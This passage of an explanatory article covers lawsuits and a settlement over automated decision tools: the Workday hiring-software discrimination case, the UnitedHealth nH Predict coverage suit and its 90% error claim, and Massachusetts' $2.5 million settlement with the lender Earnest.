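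If the judge agrees with Workday, the claim would split into individual suits, and most applicants would probably not pursue theirs. If a statistical analysis of the software cost $500,000, for example, 15,000 people sharing the cost would each pay about $33, while one applicant suing alone would have to risk the full amount to recover the pay from a job they might not have got anyway. The objection about different features has some merit, but it might justify a separate group for each feature rather than no group at all.

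In January, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) said that delays by the plaintiffs' lawyers raised serious questions about whether they could represent such a large group. Courts also disagree about whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have said they can't, but Judge Lin has said they can, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could therefore end the age claim without considering how the software treats older people.

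The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate, or that they don't.

### Evidence that stays out of the record

Workday told Reuters that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the data from its bias tests, but the magistrate judge denied the request in the same May 2026 ruling that dealt with customers' data. Attorney-client privilege protected the test data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet didn't remove that protection.

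There is a good reason for the privilege. A company that had to hand every test to its opponents might stop testing, which would be worse for applicants. But Maatman and colleagues advise their corporate clients to put lawyers in charge of bias testing so that the privilege applies. A guideline that asks companies to publish their test results then conflicts with legal advice to keep them private. One solution would be to require a short public summary, such as the impact ratios, and let companies keep the lawyers' analysis private. New York City already does something like this for the tools its law covers.

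The magistrate judge did order Workday to produce official reports about its workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. Those reports may show what Workday knew about possible disparities, but they are a poor substitute for records of its customers' applicants. Workday also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages and that their expert didn't analyse age. After more than three years, the case may reach its most important hearing without the basic comparison that Bommasani and colleagues could make because another vendor gave them its data.

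### UnitedHealth and the 90% figure

Families of patients with Medicare Advantage plans sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, in November 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement and stopped paying for nursing-home care too early. One family said it had to pay for about a year of care itself. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff and families plan, and that medical directors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

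The complaint's best-known claim is that the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If the company refused 100,000 claims, about 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, so on these numbers alone the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. It is probably below 90%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but such a high reversal rate is still a good reason to examine a sample of the uncontested refusals.

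In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions, so a court could examine whether the company had followed those documents without deciding how Medicare should work. The judge also excused the families from completing the official appeals process first, partly because further delay could cause harm.

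The ruling didn't decide whether nH Predict was inaccurate or whether staff followed it blindly. But it suggests that if an insurer promises in its members' contracts that a person will decide, it may have to prove in court that a person did. A similar promise on a corporate ethics page is usually much harder to enforce, because members haven't paid for it.

### What Earnest had to change

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over its underwriting, including its use of AI models.

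One allegation concerned the "cohort default rate", the share of a college's former students who default on their federal loans. Earnest had used it in scoring applicants who wanted to refinance their student debt. Two people with the same income and payment history could get different scores because of how other people from their colleges had fared. According to the state, this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The rate may well help to predict default, as a neighbourhood can, but using either is open to the objection that it judges applicants by other people.

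The state also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, trained models on its underwriters' inconsistent past decisions, failed to test its models for disparate impact and given some people inaccurate reasons for refusal. No court ruled on these allegations, so the record contains the state's account and the company's promises.

Earnest's promises are more specific than most guidelines. The company agreed to adopt written policies on AI, make a team responsible for oversight and keep an inventory of its models. It must test the models for unfair effects regularly and when circumstances change, look for less discriminatory alternatives, keep records and report to the attorney general. NIST and the hospital playbooks recommend much the same steps, but here a regulator can check whether the company has taken them, though the public can't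 unless the state publishes what it receives.

Massachusetts relied on its own consumer protection law as well as the federal lending act. The 2026 federal rule weakens the federal basis for a case like this one but leaves the state law in place. A lender that stops testing for disparate impact because the federal government no longer asks for it could still face a case under Massachusetts law.
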